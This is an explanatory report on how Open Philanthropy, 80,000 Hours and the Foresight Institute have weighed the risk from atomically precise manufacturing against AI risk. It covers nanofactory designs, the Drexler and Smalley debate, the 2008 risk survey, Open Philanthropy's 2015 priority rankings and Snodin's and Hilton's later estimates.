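# How Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and the Foresight Institute have ranked the risk from atomically precise manufacturing against the risk from AI

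## What atomically precise manufacturing is, and why it was once ranked beside AI (1986 to early 2014)

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is a proposed technology that would build large objects with every atom in a planned place, using computers to control how reactive molecules are moved into position. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea in the 1980s. "Molecular manufacturing" is an older name for roughly the same thing. Nobody has built such a system, and scientists disagree over whether anybody could. But for years, people who studied threats to human survival discussed APM alongside artificial intelligence (AI) as one of the gravest threats.

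Three organisations have since had to decide how much attention APM deserves. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that began as GiveWell Labs and is now called Coefficient Giving, looked into it as a cause it might fund. 80,000 Hours advises people on careers that help with the world's most pressing problems. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler and Christine Peterson founded in 1986 to prepare society for nanotechnology, now also funds work on AI safety.

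### How a nanofactory would work

Most manufacturing handles atoms in bulk. Even chip makers, Drexler wrote in *Engines of Creation* (1986), throw atoms at a surface in large groups. Living cells are more exact. A ribosome, the cell's protein-building machine, reads a strand of RNA much as an old machine tool read punched tape, and adds amino acids in the order the strand specifies. Drexler took the ribosome as proof that programmable molecular machines can exist, and he wanted a version that could build with harder materials than protein.

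Drexler described the mature form of the idea, the nanofactory, to Open Philanthropy's staff for *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015). It would be a machine of desktop size or larger, and its raw material would be small molecules made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Tiny devices driven by motors and gears would grip each reactive molecule and carry it to a chosen site on the workpiece, where it would bond. A data file would set the sequence, as in a 3D printer. The machinery would control which molecules meet and where, whereas molecules in an ordinary flask drift about and meet at random.

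Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) summarises the design in Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) for a factory that turns molecules into objects large enough to pick up. A sorting mechanism takes molecules from a solution and orients them. Mill-like machines build them into blocks up to about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Robot arms join those blocks into bigger ones, then larger and slower arms take over. After ten stages and roughly an hour, the factory finishes a product of about 1 kg. The factory would also weigh about 1 kg, so if it could make all of its own parts, it could make a second factory in about an hour.

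*Nanosystems* opens with a list of projected capabilities, some of them a little more cautious than that. Four bear on the risk:

- assembly of a 1 kg object in under 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 47 minutes;
- production systems that double the capital stock in under 10,000 seconds;
- computers that perform 10^16 instructions per second for each watt of power;
- large components with a tensile strength above 5 × 10^10 pascals, about a hundred times that of structural steel.

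All four come from calculation, and no experiment has shown any of them in a working system.

The second figure matters most for weapons. Suppose a country owns one 1 kg nanofactory that copies itself every 10,000 seconds, and each copy does the same. After 30 rounds, or about three and a half days, the country has 2^30 kg of factories, just over a million tonnes. If it then switches them to weapons, they make over a million tonnes of weapons every 2 hours 47 minutes. A single factory that made weapons from the start would have produced 30 kg in those three and a half days.

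The energy required would slow this growth. In the nanotechnology chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, of the small non-profit Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, cite a preliminary estimate of about 200 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of product. At that rate, the thirtieth doubling alone would need some 107 billion kilowatt-hours in under three hours, around ten times what all the world's power stations generate in that time. The factories would have to build their own power supply as they grew. Phoenix and Treder thought the factories could make solar collectors and feedstock plants, and guessed that doubling the factories and their supporting infrastructure might take as little as a few days. At three days per doubling, the same billionfold growth would take three months, which is far slower than the figure in *Nanosystems*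 implies but still very fast for an arms industry.

### Ordinary nanotechnology and the "universal assembler"

Most of what is now called nanotechnology is not atomically precise manufacturing (APM). The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a government research programme, defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre, a few atoms wide). That includes nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes. It also includes DNA origami, in which DNA folds itself into a designed shape in solution, and scanning tunnelling microscopes, which IBM researchers once used to spell out the company's name in single atoms. Open Philanthropy counts none of these as APM, because none allows programmable manufacture of large structures.

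Phoenix and Treder made much the same distinction. Existing methods use big machines to make tiny, simple things, which must then be added to an ordinary product, such as the particles in sunscreen that block ultraviolet light. The doubling starts only when tiny machines can build more tiny machines. Phoenix and Treder saw no global catastrophic risk in the existing methods themselves.

Drexler caused some of the confusion himself. In his 1986 book he described mobile microscopic "assemblers" and used the phrase "universal assembler" in a section heading. Critics attacked the notion of a device that could make anything. Drexler later told Open Philanthropy that APM involves no such device, and that his book had said assemblers could not build everything that could exist. He had written that, but he had also promised machines able to "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to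 exist", so the criticism had a basis in the book. *Nanosystems* replaced the mobile assembler with fixed machinery inside a factory.

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presented his exchange of letters with Drexler. Smalley had argued that an assembler would need many "fingers" to control the atoms in a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, he argued, they would be too fat to fit in the space available and too sticky to let go of what they held. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. He said his machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours. He added that enzymes and ribosomes don't need fingers either.

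Smalley objected that the enzymes chemists know need water, and that water-based chemistry cannot make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials of modern technology. If Drexler meant enzyme-like chemistry without water, Smalley wrote, that was a vast area that had eluded chemists for centuries. Drexler replied that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together at the right place and angle, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping other molecules apart.

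Smalley made his better argument in his last letter. He wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, but rarely the one the chemist wants, because the atoms must move along a particular path in many dimensions at once. He had seen no convincing case that more than a very few reactions would work reliably this way. Unlike his objection about fingers, this one applies to the design in *Nanosystems*. Drexler answered it with theoretical analysis, but no demonstration of a working factory's chemistry. Later scientific reviews left feasibility unsettled.

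### Four routes to catastrophe

The most obvious danger is cheap weapons in enormous numbers. A nanofactory would make anything in its repertoire for a user with no manufacturing skill, and a designer could have a prototype within hours of finishing a design. Phoenix and Treder imagined an uncrewed aircraft carrying thousands of smaller ones, some lighter than a gram, which would scatter and find their targets by sight. They thought it plausible that one briefcase of weapons could kill a large share of the unprotected people in a stadium. A nuclear programme is slow and expensive enough for other countries to track, but a starter factory would be easier to smuggle than a stick of gum. They did expect software to cause delays, since adding a motor to a design is much easier than controlling it in the real world.

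A second danger is how governments would react to the prospect of these weapons. Phoenix and Treder argued that the Cold War did not become open war partly because it had two main players with roughly equal forces. They expected many countries to join a race in nano-built weapons, with hidden factories and a constantly shifting balance of power. Trade would restrain these countries less once each could make its own goods, and a victor could rebuild quickly. Because production would double so fast, a lead of a few months might be decisive. The leader would then have reason to disarm its rivals before they caught up, and they would have reason to strike before its arsenal grew. If all sides accept this reasoning, a country that acquires a nanofactory and is not attacked can infer that it is first, which gives it a reason to strike at once. The result could be a ruinous war or a global dictatorship.

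This argument depends heavily on the assumptions that somebody gets a clear lead and that attack is easier than defence. Mark Gubrud had argued in 1997 that development would be too even for anyone to get far ahead. Phoenix and Treder called the balance between attack and defence one of the biggest unanswered questions, though Phoenix took the view that attack is easier in GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014). The chapter also warns that if its case for instability is wrong but governments believe it, they may launch attacks needlessly.

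In the most famous scenario, grey goo, tiny self-copying machines escape and consume the living world to make more of themselves. Drexler raised the possibility in 1986, when he still pictured free-moving assemblers. The later move to factory designs largely removed the risk of an accident. A runaway replicator would have to move about, find raw materials, process them into feedstock and power, and carry a computer holding its complete blueprint, and a stationary desktop nanofactory needs almost none of that. Drexler and Phoenix made this case in a 2004 paper, which the Foresight Institute announced in *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004). Drexler also dismissed the scenario as an "obsolete distraction" in Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*. Somebody might still build such a replicator on purpose. Phoenix and Treder saw little military use for one, but they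 could imagine an apocalyptic sect or a reckless hobbyist trying, and they doubted that anyone could clean up afterwards.

The remaining route is through computers. A machine that performs 10^16 instructions per second on one watt would make computing power extremely cheap, and Phoenix and Treder thought nano-built computers would likely lead to fully artificial intelligence. They pointed readers to Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter in the same book, in which he argues that an AI with badly specified goals could threaten human existence. The Foresight Institute has also argued that automated engineering systems might design nanofactory products thousands of times faster than human teams, so that each technology would speed up the other. On this route, APM is dangerous mainly because it would make the risk from AI arrive sooner, so this part of the danger shrinks if powerful AI arrives first by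 other means.

### How serious the risk looked in 2008

Phoenix and Treder ranked war with nano-built weapons, and domination by governments that possess them, as much greater dangers than the rest. They judged the probability of one or the other before 2100 to be high. They wrote that a nanofactory able to build nanofactories might arrive before 2020 if a programme of $100 million to $1 billion began around 2010. They did not think a delay until 2040 or 2050 was plausible, and they expected that such a delay would reduce the technology's impact anyway, because other inventions would by then offer many of the same strengths.

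No public programme of that size appeared. In the August 2014 conversation with GiveWell, Phoenix estimated spending on APM at about $1 million a year, assuming no secret project. The forecast depended on the larger funding, so the passing of 2020 does not refute it, but the lack of funding counts against the confidence that growing recognition of the technology would bring the money in.

Other people who worked on catastrophic risk took the danger seriously too. In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, held a conference on the subject, where participants gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median answers, including these:

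| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Single biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The participants gave nanotechnology weapons and AI the same 5% chance of causing extinction, but thought nanotechnology weapons were more likely to cause smaller disasters. They also gave AI a 5% chance of causing a billion deaths. They seem to have thought that an AI disaster on that scale would probably kill everyone, whereas a war with nanotechnology weapons might leave survivors.

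The survey is decent evidence that specialists in 2008 put the two technologies in the same class, but poor evidence about the actual odds. Sandberg and Bostrom called it informal and advised taking the results with a grain of salt. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, which could have raised the medians, and they did not report the number of respondents. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe, and some may have come across the case for worrying about nanotechnology there, since Treder and Phoenix offered an abstract on it, *Small Machines, Big Choices*, for the same event. The answers are also hard to reconcile, because the median chance of extinction from nanotechnology weapons is higher than the median for all wars, although most deaths from such weapons would presumably occur in a war.

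MichaelA (2020) observed in a forum post, *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, that APM had been among the most prominent existential risks until about 2010, that people discussed it less afterwards, and that few had publicly explained why.

A funder or a career adviser needs to know more than the probability of disaster, so Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours compare problems by three tests. Importance, which 80,000 Hours calls "scale", is how much is at stake. Neglectedness, which Open Philanthropy calls "crowdedness", is how little other people are already doing. They reason that the first money or researchers in a field usually achieve more than later ones. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours sometimes calls "solvability", is how far extra work would help.

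The 2008 survey is evidence only about importance, and Phoenix's figure of $1 million a year suggests that APM was about as neglected as a problem can be. Tractability was harder to show. Phoenix and Treder proposed an open research organisation that would develop defences and give them to everyone. They also suggested that, instead of full nanofactories, civilians use ready-made microscopic blocks with the dangerous functions left out. They called these ideas preliminary and said the main need was to study further what the technology could do, how soon it might arrive, and which political systems could remain stable after it arrived.

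## Open Philanthropy's investigation and its ranking of APM below AI (2014 to 2017)

By mid-2014 Open Philanthropy, then still part of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had a shortlist of global catastrophic risks it might fund work on. That June, *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger, 2014) put biosecurity first (pandemics, bioterrorism and dangerous biological research), then geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate, such as dimming sunlight) and then, with less confidence, AI. Berger thought each might carry a 1% or greater risk of extreme harm within 50 to 100 years, and that philanthropists were giving very little to address any of them. Staff had not yet looked at nanotechnology, but it was among the subjects they still hoped to study, possibly after choosing their priorities.

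The staff disagreed about AI. Alexander Berger was inclined to defer to AI researchers, most of whom did not see the rapid development of powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk. But he had seen no rigorous public assessment supporting their view, and he thought one might be worth funding even if it proved them right. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, added a note to the post saying that he found AI considerably more promising than Berger did. He thought the stakes were high enough to justify work with a fairly low chance of having any effect. He also wanted to know why so few people were preparing. He guessed that useful work was going undone, though people might have had good reason to think preparation unnecessary.

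### Beckstead's five interviews

Nick Beckstead, a research analyst, took on the shallow investigation of APM. Between August 2014 and January 2015 he interviewed five people:

- Eric Drexler;
- Chris Phoenix;
- Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield;
- Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham;
- Adam Marblestone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who also advised Open Philanthropy on science.

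Beckstead also talked informally with Drexler, read documents that Drexler gave him, and listened to three audiobooks, one of them by Drexler. When Open Philanthropy published the results in June 2015, it acknowledged that it had relied heavily on Drexler and explained that little work had been done in the field, a large share of it by him. It also disclosed that Beckstead had once worked with him at the Future of Humanity Institute. If Drexler's influence biased the investigation, it probably made APM look more feasible and important than a neutral panel would have, so it can't easily explain APM's low ranking.

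Beckstead compared his interviewees' views on whether APM is feasible with two official reviews, but he did not try to settle the question. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, reporting at the request of Congress, spent four pages on it. The committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but it did not trust them as a forecast because it thought nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or energy efficiency that such systems would reach.

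Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015) includes a calculation of the kind the committee was wary of. Drexler imagined molecular parts spaced a billionth of a metre apart and moving at 10 centimetres per second, which would let one device perform 100 million reactions per second. He cut that to 1 million as a safety margin and concluded that a metre-scale nanofactory could still make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, given enough energy and cooling. The calculation includes no rate of failed reactions, and nobody had the experimental data to estimate one.

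The committee recommended funding such experiments. In *A conversation with Eric Drexler on October 8th, 2014* (Beckstead 2014), Drexler, an interested party, said that opponents had first tried to prevent the study and then pressed for a negative verdict, and that the recommendation had disappeared from the executive summary.

The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering had been harsher in 2004, finding no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. But they discussed the idea on only two pages of a long report, and their sources were Drexler's exchange with Smalley, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist. Open Philanthropy also noticed that the two academies seemed to be criticising the free-moving assembler of 1986, so it was unclear how much of their verdict applied to a nanofactory.

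Most of the interviewees thought some form of APM was possible in principle. Moriarty, who moves single atoms with the tip of a scanning probe microscope, expected it to work for a narrow range of materials. He pointed out in GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014) that nobody had yet built even a nanoscale three-dimensional object atom by atom while controlling every atom's path. Jones and Drexler both preferred to start with "soft" materials such as DNA, which assemble themselves in water. Drexler expected soft machines to build harder ones, step by step, until a dry nanofactory became possible. Jones, in GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), could not see how anyone would make that transition, though he knew of no technical reason to rule it out.

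### How soon, and with how much warning

Open Philanthropy reported disagreement about timelines. Drexler and Phoenix thought dangerous or transformative APM might be possible within a decade, given heavy investment and agreement on how to proceed. Jones, Moriarty and Marblestone thought it was further off. Moriarty's optimistic guess was that researchers might build small three-dimensional objects atom by atom in about 30 years, by a method that would not scale up. He thought advanced APM was extremely unlikely before then. Marblestone thought it extremely unlikely that APM would cause grey goo or international instability within 10 years.

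Drexler and Phoenix were describing what a determined programme could achieve, so the split is narrower than it looks. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that he did not expect nanofactories in the next 10 years. He had told Beckstead that APM would not arrive for a long time without a change in perceptions and research priorities. So none of the five is on record as expecting APM by 2025 if research continued as it was.

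Most of them also thought that anyone watching closely would see it coming. Drexler listed measurable advances that would have to come first, such as stiffer nanostructures and molecular machines with more moving parts. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* (2014), Marblestone suggested tracking whether researchers could build in three dimensions, use a wider range of raw materials, and make larger objects with the same precision. He expected years to pass between meaningful advances, and nearly all of them to appear in published papers. If that is right, a funder can wait to act until these advances appear.

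A secret state programme could defeat this argument. Phoenix told GiveWell that such a programme might take as few as 10 years and give no warning. Observers might watch for a new Manhattan Project by looking for leading physicists and chemists who had stopped publishing, but a government could hire less prominent scientists whose absence nobody would notice. Marblestone replied that people would notice the gaps in chemical shipments, budgets and researchers' time. He also thought secrecy would slow the work, since progress in a young field depends on lucky finds such as DNA origami, which a central plan might never have produced. Drexler considered a secret project implausible in the climate of the time. Marblestone and Drexler's case seems stronger for 2014, when no government was known to want APM, but it would weaken if a government came to believe the technology worked.

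The argument also depends on somebody watching and on the warning being long enough to prepare a defence. Open Philanthropy listed the length of the warning among its unanswered questions.

### The priorities spreadsheet

Open Philanthropy ranked its causes early in 2015, after Beckstead had finished his investigation but before it published his findings. Its update on global catastrophic risks (Open Philanthropy, 2015) links to a spreadsheet in which GiveWell gave each cause a priority from 1 (highest) to 5, and informally rated both the risk and a philanthropist's opportunities to reduce it further. The table leaves out one cause that staff had not yet rated and general work that covers several risks.

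| Cause | Priority | Risk | Opportunities for a philanthropist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biosecurity | 1 | High | Relatively strong |
| Geoengineering research and governance | 2 | Medium-high | Possibly very strong |
| Geomagnetic storms | 2 | Medium-low | Relatively strong |
| Artificial intelligence | 2 | High | Highly uncertain |
| Food security | 3 | Medium; highly uncertain | Highly uncertain |
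| Nuclear weapons | 3 | Medium-high | Not many left |
| Climate change (other than geoengineering) | 4 | Medium-high | Not many left |
| Large volcanic eruptions | 4 | Low | Not many left |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | 4 | Medium | Not many known |
| Near-earth asteroids | 5 | Low | Moderate |
| Antibiotic resistance | 5 | Low | Relatively strong |
| Disaster shelters | 5 | Medium-low; highly uncertain | Not many left |

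Geomagnetic storms, disturbances from the sun that can damage power grids, ranked two places above APM although GiveWell rated the risk from them lower. A funder could take definite steps on storms by finding out how badly one would damage the grid, then perhaps paying for research on making it sturdier. For APM, GiveWell had heard no strong ideas aimed specifically at reducing the risk, and it listed the goal as "Not prioritized". Climate change shared priority 4 with APM despite a higher risk rating, because other funders already supported most of the options. Antibiotic resistance offered relatively strong opportunities but still came in the bottom group, because GiveWell rated the risk as low.

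AI rated better than APM on both risk and funding opportunities. Food security shared AI's "uncertain" rating for opportunities and APM's "medium" rating for risk, and it landed at priority 3, between the two. This suggests that the lack of anything to fund mattered about as much as the smaller perceived risk, with each lowering APM by about one place relative to AI. This is a rough reading of a dozen informal ratings, and food security may have ranked higher because it would be useful in several kinds of disaster.

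APM's "Medium" risk rating looks too low if a global war fought with APM weapons could end civilisation. GiveWell called such a war "highly uncertain but plausible", the same words it used for its most damaging AI scenario, a very powerful agent with misaligned values. But it treated the war as less damaging than grey goo, which it named as APM's most damaging scenario and judged very unlikely. Drexler and Phoenix had both told Beckstead to worry about other dangers before grey goo, and participants in the 2008 Oxford survey had also put nanotechnology weapons well ahead of accidents.

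Jones gave two reasons for thinking it about right. He doubted that APM weapons would be nearly as cheap as their raw materials, because he expected the price of a nanofactory's products to include development costs, as the price of a transistor does. He also thought other frightening weapons, such as cheap military robots, would arrive first. The price argument is weaker for a government, which could pay for a design once and then copy it a million times.

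### No research agenda to fund

The field of AI safety changed quickly in January 2015, while Open Philanthropy was settling its priorities. Open Philanthropy had paused its own AI investigation when it learned that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, was planning a conference on the subject, and it sent two people. Afterwards a wide range of experts signed an open letter, which Open Philanthropy took as agreement that AI carried real risks and that useful preparatory research could begin. Elon Musk then committed $10 million to such research. Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update". Musk's commitment made it harder to tell how much more funding AI safety needed, but it also showed that there was work to fund.

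Drexler spoke to Open Philanthropy the same month. Dario Amodei, then one of its scientific advisers and now the head of the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. Drexler said that APM had no technical safety research agenda like the one for AI, partly because the field was small and partly because he thought the danger came from deliberate misuse rather than accidents. He thought the best safeguard would be to build factories that could make only a narrow range of harmless products. Converting such a factory would be very hard without tools as dangerous as an unrestricted factory, but making sure that everyone built the restricted kind would be mainly a problem for institutions.

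Researchers can start on an engineering problem, such as how to give a machine the right goals, before the machine exists, but governments must believe a weapon is coming for arms control to work. Drexler thought large policy research efforts would be premature until more people accepted that APM was feasible, and Open Philanthropy largely agreed.

Most of the proposals Beckstead collected would therefore have promoted or assessed the technology. A funder could convene scientists to judge its feasibility and choose a development path, support the research directly, or simply monitor the field. Jones thought research funding of £10 million a year for 10 years would be enough to bring progress. Phoenix suggested paying experts to check whether a secret state programme would probably lead to a devastating war, and whether open development by academics and hobbyists would be safe. If they judged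 open development safe, the funder could encourage it. Phoenix had come to think open development less dangerous because it would be gradual and would make it harder for one country to gain a decisive lead.

### Intractable, or only neglected?

Despite the lack of proposals, GiveWell wrote in the spreadsheet that better ones might appear if APM received more attention. Five interviews would have been a thin basis for concluding that none could exist. None of the interviewees specialized in arms control, though such specialists were the natural people to ask for ideas if the problem was mainly institutional.

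A field's prospects can change quickly, as AI's did. In June 2014 Berger's main suggestion for AI was a public assessment by credible researchers, and Drexler made a similar suggestion for APM that October. Another organisation convened the AI experts, and within months the field had a $10 million research programme. Nobody did the same for APM. Open Philanthropy also didn't require a field to be large already. It gave geoengineering priority 2 while warning that a specialist in that area might have to persuade researchers to enter it.

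People had tried to convene experts on APM before. Besides the 2006 review, the Foresight Institute and several other sponsors had backed a roadmap for the technology in 2007, with help from US national laboratories. Drexler conceded that the roadmap had little visible effect. He blamed its sponsors, its missing participants and its diffuse recommendations, so he thought a better-run attempt might succeed. Jones doubted that a detailed roadmap would be useful while the problems and goals remained so unclear.

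Even a successful attempt might have done harm. Open Philanthropy was unsure whether faster progress towards APM was desirable, and Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, said that it would probably increase existential risk (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015*). He was most worried about arms races and deliberately made grey goo. The conversation took place after the ranking and cannot have caused it, but Bostrom's view strengthens the case for ranking APM below AI. Marblestone had the opposite worry, that the field would develop too slowly and its benefits in medicine and computing would be lost. Ben Snodin, who later made the case for more research on nanotechnology strategy, was still "a bit confused" about how harmful faster progress would be when he wrote *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*.

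Bostrom thought this problem could be avoided in AI. If 100 talented people joined AI safety and another 100 joined AI development, he expected existential risk to fall substantially, even if faster development was harmful in itself, because the safety field was so small that 100 people would transform it. APM had no separate safety field to join, so money for APM would mostly have bought progress towards the technology, with an uncertain effect on the danger.

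This is a better reason for the low ranking than the lack of proposals alone. It counts against funding development, and against large grants of any kind in 2015, but not against a few small grants to look for defences, study arms control or monitor the field. The warning argument somewhat supports funding that monitoring. GiveWell planned to monitor volcanoes for outstanding opportunities, though they were also at priority 4 and had a lower risk rating than APM, but it set no such goal for APM.

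### AI becomes a priority

Open Philanthropy's commitment to AI grew quickly after the ranking. Karnofsky (2016), in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, reported a $1.2 million grant for work on risks from advanced AI and made the subject a major priority for the year. Daniel Dewey would work on it full-time, with significant help from Karnofsky and from Beckstead, who had investigated APM. The only other global catastrophic risk Open Philanthropy planned to prioritise was biosecurity. Karnofsky (2016), in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, rated AI's importance "extremely high", its neglectedness high and its tractability reasonable. Open Philanthropy now considered the opportunities in AI, which had been "highly uncertain" in early 2015, good enough to build a programme on.

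Beckstead continued to follow APM. In September 2016 he spoke again with Drexler and Marblestone, who had just helped run a workshop on a "molecular 3D printer", partly funded by the US Department of Energy. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Adam Marblestone and Dr. Eric Drexler* (2016) describes a device made of self-assembled molecules that would work in solution. External signals would move its working tip in small steps to a chosen spot, where the tip would either hold a building block of a few hundred atoms in place until it bonded, or activate the spot so that a drifting block would attach. Most participants thought ordinary self-assembly could probably match any useful product that a first project could make, but they expected a working printer to attract interest as a milestone.

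Marblestone put the cost of substantial progress at about $50 million, or $10 million for each of several laboratories over about five years. Drexler estimated $10 million to $20 million a year for three to five years, or $30 million to $100 million in total. By 2016, a funder therefore had a fairly concrete way to advance APM, but nobody in the recorded conversation proposed a way to make it safer.

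Open Philanthropy also drew on nanotechnology's history for lessons about how to build a field. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because they resembled the young field of AI risk research. He grouped molecular nanotechnology with cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them later, as fields that had grown unusually slowly. He thought doubts about feasibility might explain this entirely. But he also noticed that advocates in both fields had courted the public before doing much technical work, and had dismissed scientists in neighbouring fields whose help they needed. Those scientists (chemists, in the case of nanotechnology) then worked to keep them out. He was very uncertain whether any of this had made much difference.

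The explanation matters for tractability, because a respected funder might have brought researchers back if hostility had kept them away. Phoenix favoured that account, and said that scientists working on APM had faced limits on their careers since the mid-1990s. Jones instead thought the science was hard. He estimated that funders had put around £1 billion into scanning tunnelling microscopy, a crucial tool for one route to APM, and said that funding for at least one prominent line of work on moving atoms had declined after the hoped-for advances failed to come. His figure also complicates the claim that APM was neglected, since very little money went to APM by name but a great deal went to tools it would need. By either measure, there was still little work on the risks.

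A web search found no later grant for APM from Open Philanthropy, which is weak evidence that it made none. Open Philanthropy has a public database of its grants but uses its own rules to decide which to include, so even a grant's absence from the database would not prove that it was never made.

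## 80,000 Hours' profile of APM and its later turn to AI (2020 to 2026)

In May 2022 Ben Snodin, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, made a new case for working on the risks of nanotechnology in a post titled *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*. He had a relevant PhD and had spent the equivalent of about nine months thinking about the subject full-time, some of it at the Future of Humanity Institute. He wrote the post for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. The post soon became the main new source for 80,000 Hours' advice on APM.

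### Snodin's estimates

Snodin set a lower standard than Drexler. He was interested in APM that could make a wide range of complex, high-performance products for $1,000 per kilogram or less, with each kilogram of machinery producing a kilogram of goods within three days. Drexler had projected about $1 per kilogram and three hours. Snodin used "advanced nanotechnology" for any nanoscale machinery that could roughly match his standard, even if it lacked a nanofactory's stiff parts and mechanical positioning.

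He guessed there was a 20–70% chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible in principle, leaving aside whether anyone could afford to build it. Much of that probability came from the broad definition of advanced nanotechnology. For APM that met his standard, he guessed only 5–25%. He gave a 50% chance that such intricate machinery could work at all and, if it could, a 10–50% chance that it could reach the required cost and speed, since it might be too unreliable or too expensive to maintain.

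Snodin estimated a 4–5% chance that advanced nanotechnology arrives by 2040, allowing for the possibility that it can't be built at all. He put the chance that it arrives by then and before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, at 1–2%. The other 3%, most of the total, was the chance that it arrives after transformative AI. He got this figure by multiplying three guesses: a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible, and a 40% chance that it would follow before 2040 if both were true.

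Snodin gave no figure for arrival by 2040 if the technology is possible, but dividing his overall estimate by the chance of feasibility gives between 6% (4% divided by 70%) and 25% (5% divided by 20%). The upper end is probably too high, because he assumed a 50% chance of feasibility when he worked out the AI part, so anyone who thinks the chance is only 20% would also need a lower overall estimate than 4–5%. Using 50% throughout gives 8–10%.

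Snodin called his 2040 figures "very made up and not stable". He guessed that researchers had come perhaps 10% of the way to APM in 35 years, and he saw few commercial uses for the early steps. But hardly anyone had made a concentrated effort, so the slow pace was weak evidence about what a well-funded programme could do.

One commenter found even 1–2% astonishingly high and put the chance below 1 in 10,000. The commenter argued that no existing research programme was heading towards APM, and that a small number of researchers would have to make several breakthroughs in a row. The commenter also doubted parts of *Nanosystems*, because some of the best nanoscale bearings seemed to have friction orders of magnitude higher than Drexler's figures, and simulations were too slow and inaccurate to replace much of the laboratory work. Snodin agreed that the field was not on track, but thought it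 very hard to be 99.99% confident about anything of this kind. He was mainly thinking of an AI that fell short of transformative but still sped up the relevant science. The commenter doubted that machine learning would help much with structures so unlike those in its training data.

Snodin also counted the lack of a published refutation of Drexler slightly in Drexler's favour. The commenter replied that scientists who decide the idea won't work have nothing to gain from writing a paper about it, which seems right and makes the lack of a refutation hard to interpret. Their estimates for the arrival of APM without transformative AI differ by a factor of at least 100, and no experiment available in 2022 could have shown which was closer.

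Based on his estimates, Snodin called for only a small effort, with two or three people spending at least half their time on nanotechnology strategy within three years, and perhaps the equivalent of four full-time people within five. They could work out what they would do if they knew the technology was coming in 2032, produce better forecasts, and identify the bottlenecks and research groups to watch. For a newcomer equally suited to each field, he ranked nanotechnology strategy a bit below AI safety, AI governance and biological risk.

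### Hilton's profile of July 2022

Benjamin Hilton wrote the APM profile that 80,000 Hours published two months later. He based it largely on Snodin's post and Open Philanthropy's 2015 investigation, so 80,000 Hours' agreement with Open Philanthropy is only partly independent evidence. He used Snodin's 20–70% estimate for advanced nanotechnology and left out the 5–25% estimate for APM. A footnote explained that the two technologies were similar in nature and impact, but a reader could easily conclude that Snodin rated APM's chances about three times as high as he did.

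Hilton warned of cheap new weapons and of better computers that might increase the risk from AI, largely the same dangers that Phoenix and Treder had described in 2008. A commenter added the spread of nuclear weapons, quoting a review by Michael Aird, who had noted in a 2020 forum post that interest in APM had faded. Aird thought APM might let states build thousands or even millions of warheads. He conceded that some nuclear powers could already build far more warheads than they do and seem not to want them, though North Korea and Pakistan may be building as fast as their economies allow. APM also rearranges atoms but can't turn one element into another, so a new nuclear power would still need uranium or plutonium, though APM might make the enrichment equipment cheaper.

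Hilton also listed potential benefits of APM, namely cheaper energy, removal of carbon dioxide from the air, better medicine and cheap manufacturing of almost anything. Some of these depend heavily on how much APM would cost. A commenter on Snodin's post calculated that solar cells of ordinary thickness would cost about $5 per watt at $1,000 per kilogram, well above the price of existing cells, but half a cent per watt at Drexler's figure of $1 per kilogram. Hilton also thought APM might reduce existential risk by improving the response to pandemics or by giving states useful weapons that threaten humanity less than nuclear ones.

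He concluded that 80,000 Hours, like Open Philanthropy before it, did not know whether developing APM would be good or bad overall. Snodin was just as unsure and concluded that people should avoid speeding APM up for now, because faster progress might be hard to reverse and waiting would give them time to learn more.

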